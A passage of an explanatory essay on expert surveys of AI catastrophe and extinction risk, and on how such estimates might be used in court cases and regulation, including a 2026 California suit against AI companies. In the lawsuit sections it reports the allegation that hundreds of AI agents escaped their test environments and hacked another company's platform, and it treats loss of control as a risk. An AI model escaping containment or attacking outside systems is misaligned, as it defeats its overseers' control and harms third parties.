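| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

All respondents also got a broader question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%. The 2022 medians were the same.

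The AI Impacts survey question covered both human extinction and people surviving with no control over their future, so a respondent who answered 5 percent may not have meant a 5 percent chance of extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all said that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. In its defense of the survey, *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, AI Impacts concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

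The answers are also old. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took less than three. Nobody knows whether the same people would now estimate a higher risk of catastrophe. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

### How the answers move with the wording

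Respondents asked about losing control of AI gave a higher mean probability that it would end humanity (19.4%) than those asked the general question (16.2%). The first figure should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could end humanity. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 round had a similar gap. Apparently a specific mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine, so people find it more likely.

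Wording made a much bigger difference to dates. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* not until 2116. They put machines that could do every task 17 years away when given a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when given a year and asked for the probability.

The most alarming example is another survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute gave to college graduates in connection with its tournament. One group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X." Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of other respondents. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents have this problem, because someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number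 would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show what the researchers would have answered if they had first seen the odds of rare events.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked an audience at Harvard University an adapted version of the general question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. The gap has several possible causes, because the audience had chosen to attend, the question included an extra phrase about unimpeded AI development, and more than two years had passed between the surveys. Still, a lawyer who wanted a high estimate could commission a survey of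 a similar audience.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel

The institute's 2022 tournament ran from June to October. Its questions defined a catastrophe as the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

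Grace and colleagues give the tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI as 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among the AI specialists. A group of 15 specialists in existential risk typically said 4.75%. The AI specialists' 3% is close to AI Impacts' 5%, but the tournament asked only about extinction by 2100.

Since 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of the public, superforecasters, and experts such as computer scientists and economists. The May and June 2026 wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts gave estimates for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant,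 and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each of these figures is conditional on a scenario, so none is the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. That also depends on how likely rapid progress is. If only the two scenarios in the table existed, a person who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would get

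0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

by 2100, and a person who gave it 75% would get 8%.

The LEAP panel asked experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario, and their average answer was 23%. The panel's 2025 report originally seemed to present this figure as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert could answer 23% and still think rapid progress impossible, if they expected those panelists to be mistaken. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's announcement.

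The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave it a median probability of 62%, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were therefore more worried than experts about this disaster, whereas in 2022 they were less worried than experts about extinction. Experts gave a 25% chance that the disaster, if it happens, will happen by 2031, which implies a probability of about 0.62 × 0.25 = 16% by that year.

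### Eighteen risks at 10 percent or more

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy.

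The experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organizations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and did not fall below 5% for any.

What do eighteen risks of 10% add up to? If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

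1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If many AI risks each had a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe, and the catastrophes always happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be 10%. Suppose instead that AI development has a 20% chance of going badly wrong, that each risk then has an independent 50% chance of becoming a catastrophe, and that otherwise none does. Each risk still has a 10% chance, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost exactly 20%.

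The study doesn't report the probability of at least one catastrophe. A footnote warns readers not to infer that the experts thought this was highly likely, because the study didn't assess the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The outcomes certainly overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. On the study's own averages, the probability of at least one catastrophe can't be below 21.5%, because it can't be lower than the probability of any particular one. Asking each expert for this probability would have greatly narrowed the range of possible values.

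The definition of "catastrophic" causes as much trouble as the arithmetic. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Five years at that rate comes to about $105 billion, so an expert who added up AI-assisted fraud over the whole period might pass the $100 billion threshold without any single disaster. The researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks were already causing larger losses each year. This left the scale with no level for losses between those two amounts.

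The study's 21.5% for a single risk is higher than the 16% that the institute's panel implied for an AI disaster with the same $100 billion threshold and a far lower death threshold. The gap is partly because one figure is a mean and the other a median, and partly because the Delphi definition includes political harms. Even so, the two figures are hard to reconcile.

### How the surveys would look to a court

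Most surveys in American courts are offered in trademark and advertising disputes. The Federal Judicial Center's *Manual for Complex Litigation* tells judges to ask whether the surveyor chose the right population, drew a representative sample, asked clear, non-leading questions, and kept the process objective.

AI Impacts surveyed a suitable population for finding out what machine-learning researchers think. It contacted every author it could reach from a public list of publication venues instead of choosing experts itself. In a trademark case, surveying the right population is enough because consumers' beliefs are the fact in dispute. In a case about the danger of AI, researchers' beliefs are only evidence of that danger, and publishing a paper on image recognition doesn't make someone an expert on whether people can control advanced AI. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had taken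 a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

The Delphi study's panel, by contrast, knows the subject, but people who choose to work on AI risk are likely to think the risks are large. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) took part. The rest of the panel came through routes that included a public self-nomination form. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

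An opposing lawyer would first raise the 15% response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Of the respondents who were asked the general question, 47% answered 10% or more. If every non-respondent would have answered below 10%, the share among everyone contacted would be 7%. If they would all have answered 10% or more, it would be 92%. The survey data alone can't rule out either extreme.

AI Impacts has good evidence that neither is close to the truth. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so unconcerned people weren't leaving when extinction came up. The best check is to look at people who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI, and their median was also 5%, so committed worriers didn't produce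 the result. The views of the 85% who didn't respond remain unknown. AI Impacts also found that women were about a third less likely than average to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people it contacted.

The AI Impacts survey is again easier to defend against the objection that its questions were leading, because it tested them by having people think aloud while answering. The Delphi study tested its severity scale the same way, but some of its risk descriptions assume part of the answer. For example, one of the 24 risks is "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm," and a lawyer would object to asking how likely mass harm is to be catastrophic.

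### How they look as elicitations

A survey can meet all of these tests and still be a poor elicitation. AI Impacts' respondents spent about a quarter of an hour on dozens of subjects, while each of EPA's experts on fine particles spent about eight hours on one. The AI Impacts respondents had no common file of evidence and no facilitator to ask what would make them wrong. They also didn't have to give reasons for their answers, so a judge couldn't find out why the median researcher said 5% and not 2%.

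The Delphi study did better at collecting reasons. Its experts could explain their ratings, and the researchers shared the explanations with everyone in the next round. One expert wrote that dangerous capabilities emerge from scaling up AI systems, "which makes them difficult to predict and control." That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 21% rather than 5%. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarize belief and aren't calibrated frequencies, and that their experts had no track record as forecasters.

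The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest to a scored elicitation because it mixes distant questions with ones that soon have answers. In spring 2026 it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours, measured by the time a human expert would need. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. Answers like these could eventually show which panelists understand the pace of AI progress.

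Near-term forecasts can also help show whether pessimists are poor forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which three quarters gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research skill were mostly accurate. This is evidence against dismissing them as poor forecasters, but it doesn't test their estimates of catastrophe risk, for the reasons that apply to any record on near-term questions.

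### Estimating the steps instead

Another approach is to stop asking experts for the whole probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a harm into steps, estimate each one without AI, and then estimate how much AI changes it. They developed the method on cyberattacks, where

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

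In a hypothetical example, a hundred groups each make ten attempts a year, and each attempt must get through three stages with chances of 50%, 40% and 10%. Then 2% of the 1,000 attempts succeed, causing $60 million in damage at $3 million each. If AI raises the chances to 60%, 60% and 20%, the success rate rises to 7.2% and the damage to $216 million. An opponent can challenge the 20% estimate without disputing anything else, and a year later investigators can count the attacks.

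The experts give each estimate as a range and revise it after discussion. A simulation then combines the ranges, as in an earthquake study. The method also links the estimates to benchmark scores, so analysts can update them when a new model comes out.

Few people know both AI and a particular kind of attack, so Murray and colleagues also try using language models as the experts, after checking their answers against those of people. The advantage is that an analyst can ask a language model hundreds of questions with known answers, far more than any human expert would answer. But answers from copies of one model are not independent opinions, and if the model has learned a common mistake from its training data, all the copies will probably repeat it.

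Murray and colleagues intend the method to also cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI. The steps are much harder to check in these areas, since no one can count past losses of control on the scale people fear.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 experts and drew on it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* to list what the field still lacks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling, but there is no consensus on what that is. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody has a comparable list for general-purpose AI because it works in open-ended settings.

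Jackson and colleagues compare the step-by-step method with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on whether certain others have happened. A network would require the Delphi experts to estimate how much more likely a weapons catastrophe becomes once AI has dangerous capabilities, and the joint probability could then be calculated. Covering every combination of 18 yes-or-no events takes 262,143 probabilities, but a network in which each event depends directly on at most two others needs no more than 72. Someone still has to supply those probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated ones from specialists.

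### The September 2026 dispute

Most people first saw these figures in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

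The figures in the coverage described different events. Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% was for human extinction. The 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was for things going "really, really badly." Nolan called Hubinger's figure close to the 10% median from AI Impacts' 2022 question about losing control. But that question had no deadline and included disempowerment, while Hubinger's figure was for everyone dying within ten years. A person could consistently give 10% to the survey question and well under 1% to Hubinger's scenario.

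Axios compared Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of catastrophe. It explained that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public had no way to know that. An aircraft maker's figure would be based on test flights and failure records, and people reasonably assumed that Hubinger's was based on similar evidence.

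### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had objected to this kind of estimate two years earlier in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that a forecast can be trusted when it rests on a record of similar past events or a well-tested theory. In their view, forecasts of extinction by AI rest only on personal judgment, and putting a number on that judgment makes it look more solid than it is.

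Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions can't show that their estimates of very rare events are reliable. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. Almost certainly none of them happens. But if 1% had been right, there would still have been a 37% chance that none happened, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecaster overstated the risk a hundredfold. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk levels, including very low ones.

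AI Impacts gives two replies to the general complaint that experts have no valid basis for such guesses. First, the survey disproved a common belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which it could do even if every individual estimate was poor. Second, governments can't avoid guessing, because when they leave a technology alone they are also assuming something about its dangers, usually without saying what. AI Impacts adds that its figures are rough and that more analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar.

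Regulators use judged probabilities for events nobody has seen, such as those from the volcano panel at Yucca Mountain. But those experts could date and map old eruptions, and their highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 20. The college graduates' answers about AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording. If AI researchers were equally sensitive to wording, their 5% could have been 1 in 20 million, a risk that many regulators would ignore. If they weren't, 5% would at least be a stable opinion, and even if it were 1,000 times too high, the risk would be 1 in 20,000. AI Impacts could test this by giving half of its next respondents the lightning example before they answer.

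## How an AI catastrophe estimate could enter a case or a rule

When Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept extinction out of Musk's trial, she said that a federal court might one day hold a trial on the safety risks of AI. A state court may hold one first. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from running the research that leads to stronger ones.

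The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a judge to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They say the companies are creating a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or property. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with harm the nonprofits say has already happened. In July, for example, hundreds of AI agents allegedly escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform.

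The nonprofits then quote Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world." They say independent experts back up these warnings, but their opening pages cite no survey of researchers, and most of the footnotes there are to press reports of what executives said. Relying on executives' remarks was probably sensible, because they are much easier to get into evidence than a survey.

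Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. Florida had asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions another suit accusing several of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

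### A company leader's own number

In federal court and in California, the hearsay rule doesn't exclude a party's own statement when the opposing party offers it. The speaker doesn't need expertise or firsthand knowledge. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), a family claimed that a wolf kept at an employee's home had bitten their small son. The employee hadn't seen it happen, but he left his boss a note saying "Sophie bit a child." A federal appeals court held that the jury should have heard about the note. By the same reasoning, Amodei's 25% estimate can be admitted against Anthropic even if he can't explain where he got it.

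An executive's estimate can't be admitted against another company, such as Google or Meta. In the wolf case, the court admitted the minutes of a board meeting as evidence against the center but not against the employee, who hadn't attended. A judge hearing claims against five companies would have to keep track of which executive's estimate is admissible against which company.

Altman made his end-of-the-world remark some months before OpenAI existed, so it isn't the company's statement, and the San Francisco suit doesn't name him as a defendant. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs does seek to hold him personally liable, and in that case the remark could be admitted against him regardless of when he made it. The remark also sounds like a joke, since he added that in the meantime there would be "great companies."

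The nonprofits will also need better proof that the executives said these things. Their source for Amodei's 25% is a Yahoo News article, which is itself hearsay. They could fix this with a recording or by questioning Amodei under oath.

Amodei could then explain what he meant, and the number might turn out to be only a rough way of saying that he is worried. Anthropic's warning to investors two days before the suit would be harder to explain away. Its stock offering documents said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But companies list nearly every conceivable danger in such documents to protect themselves from shareholder suits, and this warning describes the size of the harm without giving a probability.

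### A witness's own estimate, with or without a survey

The relevance objection that helped keep out Russell's testimony on catastrophe mostly disappears in a nuisance case, because the judge must consider the size of the danger. The nonprofits would need a witness who adopts a number and can show how the evidence leads to it. This is easiest for the early steps, where a witness can point to escaped agents and failed safety tests as evidence that companies sometimes lose control of their systems. The jump from those incidents to a 5% chance of human extinction would be harder to defend under *Sargon*, California's rule against speculative opinion.

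Two California Supreme Court decisions help the witness. *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) held that judges, not juries, decide claims under the Unfair Competition Law, so the testimony would not risk frightening a jury. *People v. McDonald* (1984) held that the state's general-acceptance test for new scientific techniques didn't apply to a psychologist's ordinary expert opinion about eyewitnesses. Oddly, this could mean that a witness who used Cooke's formula to combine a panel's answers would have to prove that scientists generally accept the formula, while one who just gave an opinion would not.

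In federal court, a witness could rely on a survey under Rule 703 if specialists in AI risk would reasonably rely on one in their own work. These specialists cite surveys, but mostly to describe what other researchers think. The witness would have to show that specialists also use surveys to estimate the risk itself.

Cross-examination would then be awkward. If the witness would have given the same figure without the survey, the survey adds nothing. If the figure comes straight from the survey, the witness is a conduit for other people's opinions, which the judge wouldn't allow in Musk's case. A survey could reasonably affect a witness's own estimate, as a doctor may become more confident in a diagnosis after hearing that a colleague agrees. But the doctor can ask the colleague why, while a witness relying on the AI Impacts survey can't ask the median researcher to explain their answer.

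### A poll as evidence of what experts think

A lawyer could offer the same survey only to show that experts are worried or that they disagree. The survey is direct evidence of that, since it measured their opinions. Judges have seen polls of scientists used this way, because general acceptance was once the only test for admitting scientific evidence and is still a factor.

Polygraph tests are the best-known example. Two polls of a society of psychophysiologists, in the 1980s and early 1990s, found that about 60% considered the polygraph a useful diagnostic tool when combined with other information. *The Validity of the Lie Detector* (Iacono and Lykken, 1997) reported that only 36% of surveyed members of the same society thought the most common type of test rested on sound psychological principles. A scientist could consistently find the polygraph useful and doubt those principles, but each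 side had a poll to show a judge. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court called the scientific community "extremely polarized" and upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials.

Polls on eyewitness memory have been more useful. In *On the "General Acceptance" of Eyewitness Testimony Research*, Kassin, Tubb and colleagues (2001) asked 64 psychologists about 30 findings. Almost all thought one finding, that the wording of a question can change what a witness reports, was reliable enough to present in court. Their agreement carries weight because they were summarizing experiments that a skeptical judge could read, whereas respondents to a poll on AI extinction are mostly guessing.

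Still, a poll of AI researchers could matter in a case that depends on what a company should have foreseen, or on whether a protester's fear was reasonable. An opponent would ask the judge to limit its use to that purpose, but a judge or juror who has heard that half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more may find that limit hard to apply.

### A forecast from an AI system

Lawyers may soon offer forecasts that no person made. Courts generally don't treat a machine's output as hearsay, because hearsay rules cover statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), for example, the Ninth Circuit admitted a location that Google Earth had marked automatically from coordinates. An AI forecaster's "3% by 2050" might therefore avoid the hearsay objection that blocked Russell's percentages, although a model trained on human writing may largely repeat human estimates that a judge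 would exclude.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would partly close this gap. It would apply Rule 702's standards for data and method to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence would have to meet Rule 702 when a witness presented it. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary's rule-makers published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule couldn't take effect before December 2027, and it wouldn't bind California's state courts.

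An AI forecaster could satisfy one part of Rule 702 better than a human expert, because a lawyer can test it on thousands of questions with known answers and repeat a question in different words. The other side would want proof that the answers weren't in its training data, and would also object, as with superforecasters, that accuracy on such questions shows little about extinction.

### An agency's record, and the EU's code

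Anyone can put a survey in an agency's record, without a witness, by attaching it to a comment on a proposed rule. The agency would have to explain why it relied on AI Impacts' 5% rather than the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it wouldn't have to produce any respondents. In the United States, the harder problem is finding a statute that authorizes the rule. Congress has told EPA to act on air pollution that may endanger the public, but has given no agency a similar instruction about AI. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so relying on an old statute to regulate a new technology has become riskier.

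The European Union has a statute. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The code covers four risks in particular:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For each risk, a company that signs the code must estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may draw on expert panels, surveys and forecasts as well as tests of the model.

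The code doesn't require a number. A company may give a probability distribution, or it may write "unlikely" in one box and "high" in another. "Unlikely" can then cause the same problem O'Hagan found with "almost sure," because the code has no fixed scale like the IPCC's to tie the word to a range. The company also sets its own criteria for what risk is acceptable and explains them to the EU's AI Office.

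In an American court, a plaintiff who obtained one of those reports could offer its estimate against the company, just like Amodei's 25%, because the estimate is the company's own statement. It would probably carry more weight than a remark in an interview, since the company would have had to document how it reached the figure. Company lawyers therefore have a good reason to prefer a word like "unlikely" to a number like "4%."

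### How probable the harm has to be

If a judge accepts a 5% estimate of an AI catastrophe within a century, the estimate's effect on the case depends on the legal question, as the table shows.

| Purpose | What the law asks | What 5% does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving that a defendant caused an injury | More likely than not | Fails |
| Standing to sue in federal court | Harm that is "certainly impending," or a "substantial risk" of it | Unclear |
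| Federal preliminary injunction | Irreparable harm is likely before the case ends | Fails |
| Negligence | Precaution costs less than probability × loss | Easily passes, but someone must already have suffered harm |
| Endangerment statute | Reason to anticipate danger | Probably passes |

**Causation.** A person who sues for damages must normally prove a better than 50% chance that the defendant caused the injury. Some states make an exception for future harm when the plaintiff already has an injury. In *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990), Connecticut's highest court let a jury compensate a woman for the 8 to 16% chance that a surgeon's mistake would lead to a bowel obstruction. This exception would not cover a claim based only on the risk of extinction, because the plaintiff would have no existing injury, and nobody would be left to bring a claim after an extinction.

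**Standing.** Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who face a real injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls abroad. The Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending." It acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk," but it never said what percentage is substantial.

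A 5% risk is far larger than the one at issue in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). The environmental group challenged EPA's exemptions for a fumigant that damages the ozone layer. The D.C. Circuit first dismissed the case because the yearly risk to any one person seemed trivial. On rehearing, the same judges considered lifetime risk instead and found that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would get skin cancer because of the rule. That was enough for standing, although each member's own risk was well under 1 in 100,000.

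But this reasoning doesn't apply very well to AI. If skin cancers strike members independently and the group expects two to four cases, the chance that at least one member gets cancer is between 86% and 98%. An AI catastrophe would kill all the members or none, so if its probability is 5%, the chance that it kills at least one member is also 5%, however many people join.

The San Francisco nonprofits may get into court without proving any probability of catastrophe. State courts don't apply the federal standing test, and the Unfair Competition Law requires the plaintiff to have lost money or property. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with AI's dangers. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors'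 group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

**Injunctions.** In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about Navy sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants an order before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, and that a possibility isn't enough. The harm also has to be likely before the court can decide the case. If a 5% risk is spread evenly over a century, the risk during two years of litigation is

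1 − 0.95^(2/100) ≈ 0.1%

Even Anthropic's Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within a decade comes to only about 2% over two years. A plaintiff would do better to argue that further hacking by escaped agents is likely, since the companies have already investigated such incidents. The plaintiff could also argue that the dangerous decision, not the catastrophe, will come before trial.

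California judges weigh both the strength of the case and the harm to each side, so a very strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Nuisance law offers some support for going further. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the removal of a hazardous waste site above an old mine before anyone had been hurt, because serious harm was highly probable. Justice Ryan, writing only for himself in a concurrence, thought requiring a high probability was too strict and would have accepted a lower one when the possible harm is severe, which is close to the approach in *Ethyl*, the leaded gasoline case.

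A California judge probably would not freeze the most advanced work of five companies on that basis. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of control problems substantial but the case for this injunction much harder to make. California courts may also decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when that would make the judge an industry's regulator.

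**Negligence.** In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while nobody was aboard to notice. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident times the loss:

B < P × L

If an AI catastrophe killed 340 million Americans and each death were valued at $10 million, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion. At a 5% probability, the expected loss is $170 trillion, so almost any precaution looks worthwhile. If the true probability were 1 in 20 million, the expected loss would be $170 million.

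The relevant probability is the amount by which the precaution reduces the risk. A pause that cut the risk from 5% to 4.9% would be worth 0.1% of the loss, or $3.4 trillion. That is still a huge sum, but the witness would have to defend a difference of 0.1 percentage points between two guesses.

**Endangerment.** A 5% estimate is most useful under a statute like the one in *Ethyl*, which lets an agency act on a small chance of a very large harm. Some statutes give private citizens a similar right. The federal hazardous waste law, for example, lets them sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment," and a federal appeals court held in *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006) that they don't have to show harm is more likely than not. If Congress wrote those words into an AI law, the nonprofits' case would be much easier.

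### The suit to save the Earth from a particle collider

A federal court has dismissed a lawsuit over a possible global catastrophe without weighing the scientific evidence. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the border of France and Switzerland, which they feared could create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the planet. Judge Helen Gillmor of the federal court in Hawaii acknowledged that scientists disagreed, but she dismissed the case because American environmental law applied only to major federal actions, and the United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost and didn't control it.

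The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2010, holding that a "speculative fear of future harm" wasn't an injury. It added that the alleged injury, "destruction of the earth," had nothing to do with the government's failure to write an environmental report.

Wagner and Sancho had a much weaker case on the facts than the nonprofits do. Cosmic rays have hit the Earth and other bodies at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying them, so physicists had something like a record of past events to reason from. The people running the collider said it was safe. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, and some of the people building it put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 25%. The nonprofits have also sued the companies doing the work, so a judge could order the defendants to stop.

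But an order against five American companies wouldn't bind a developer in China or anywhere else. The judge would need an estimate of how much the order would reduce the risk, and the surveys that produced the 5% didn't cover that.
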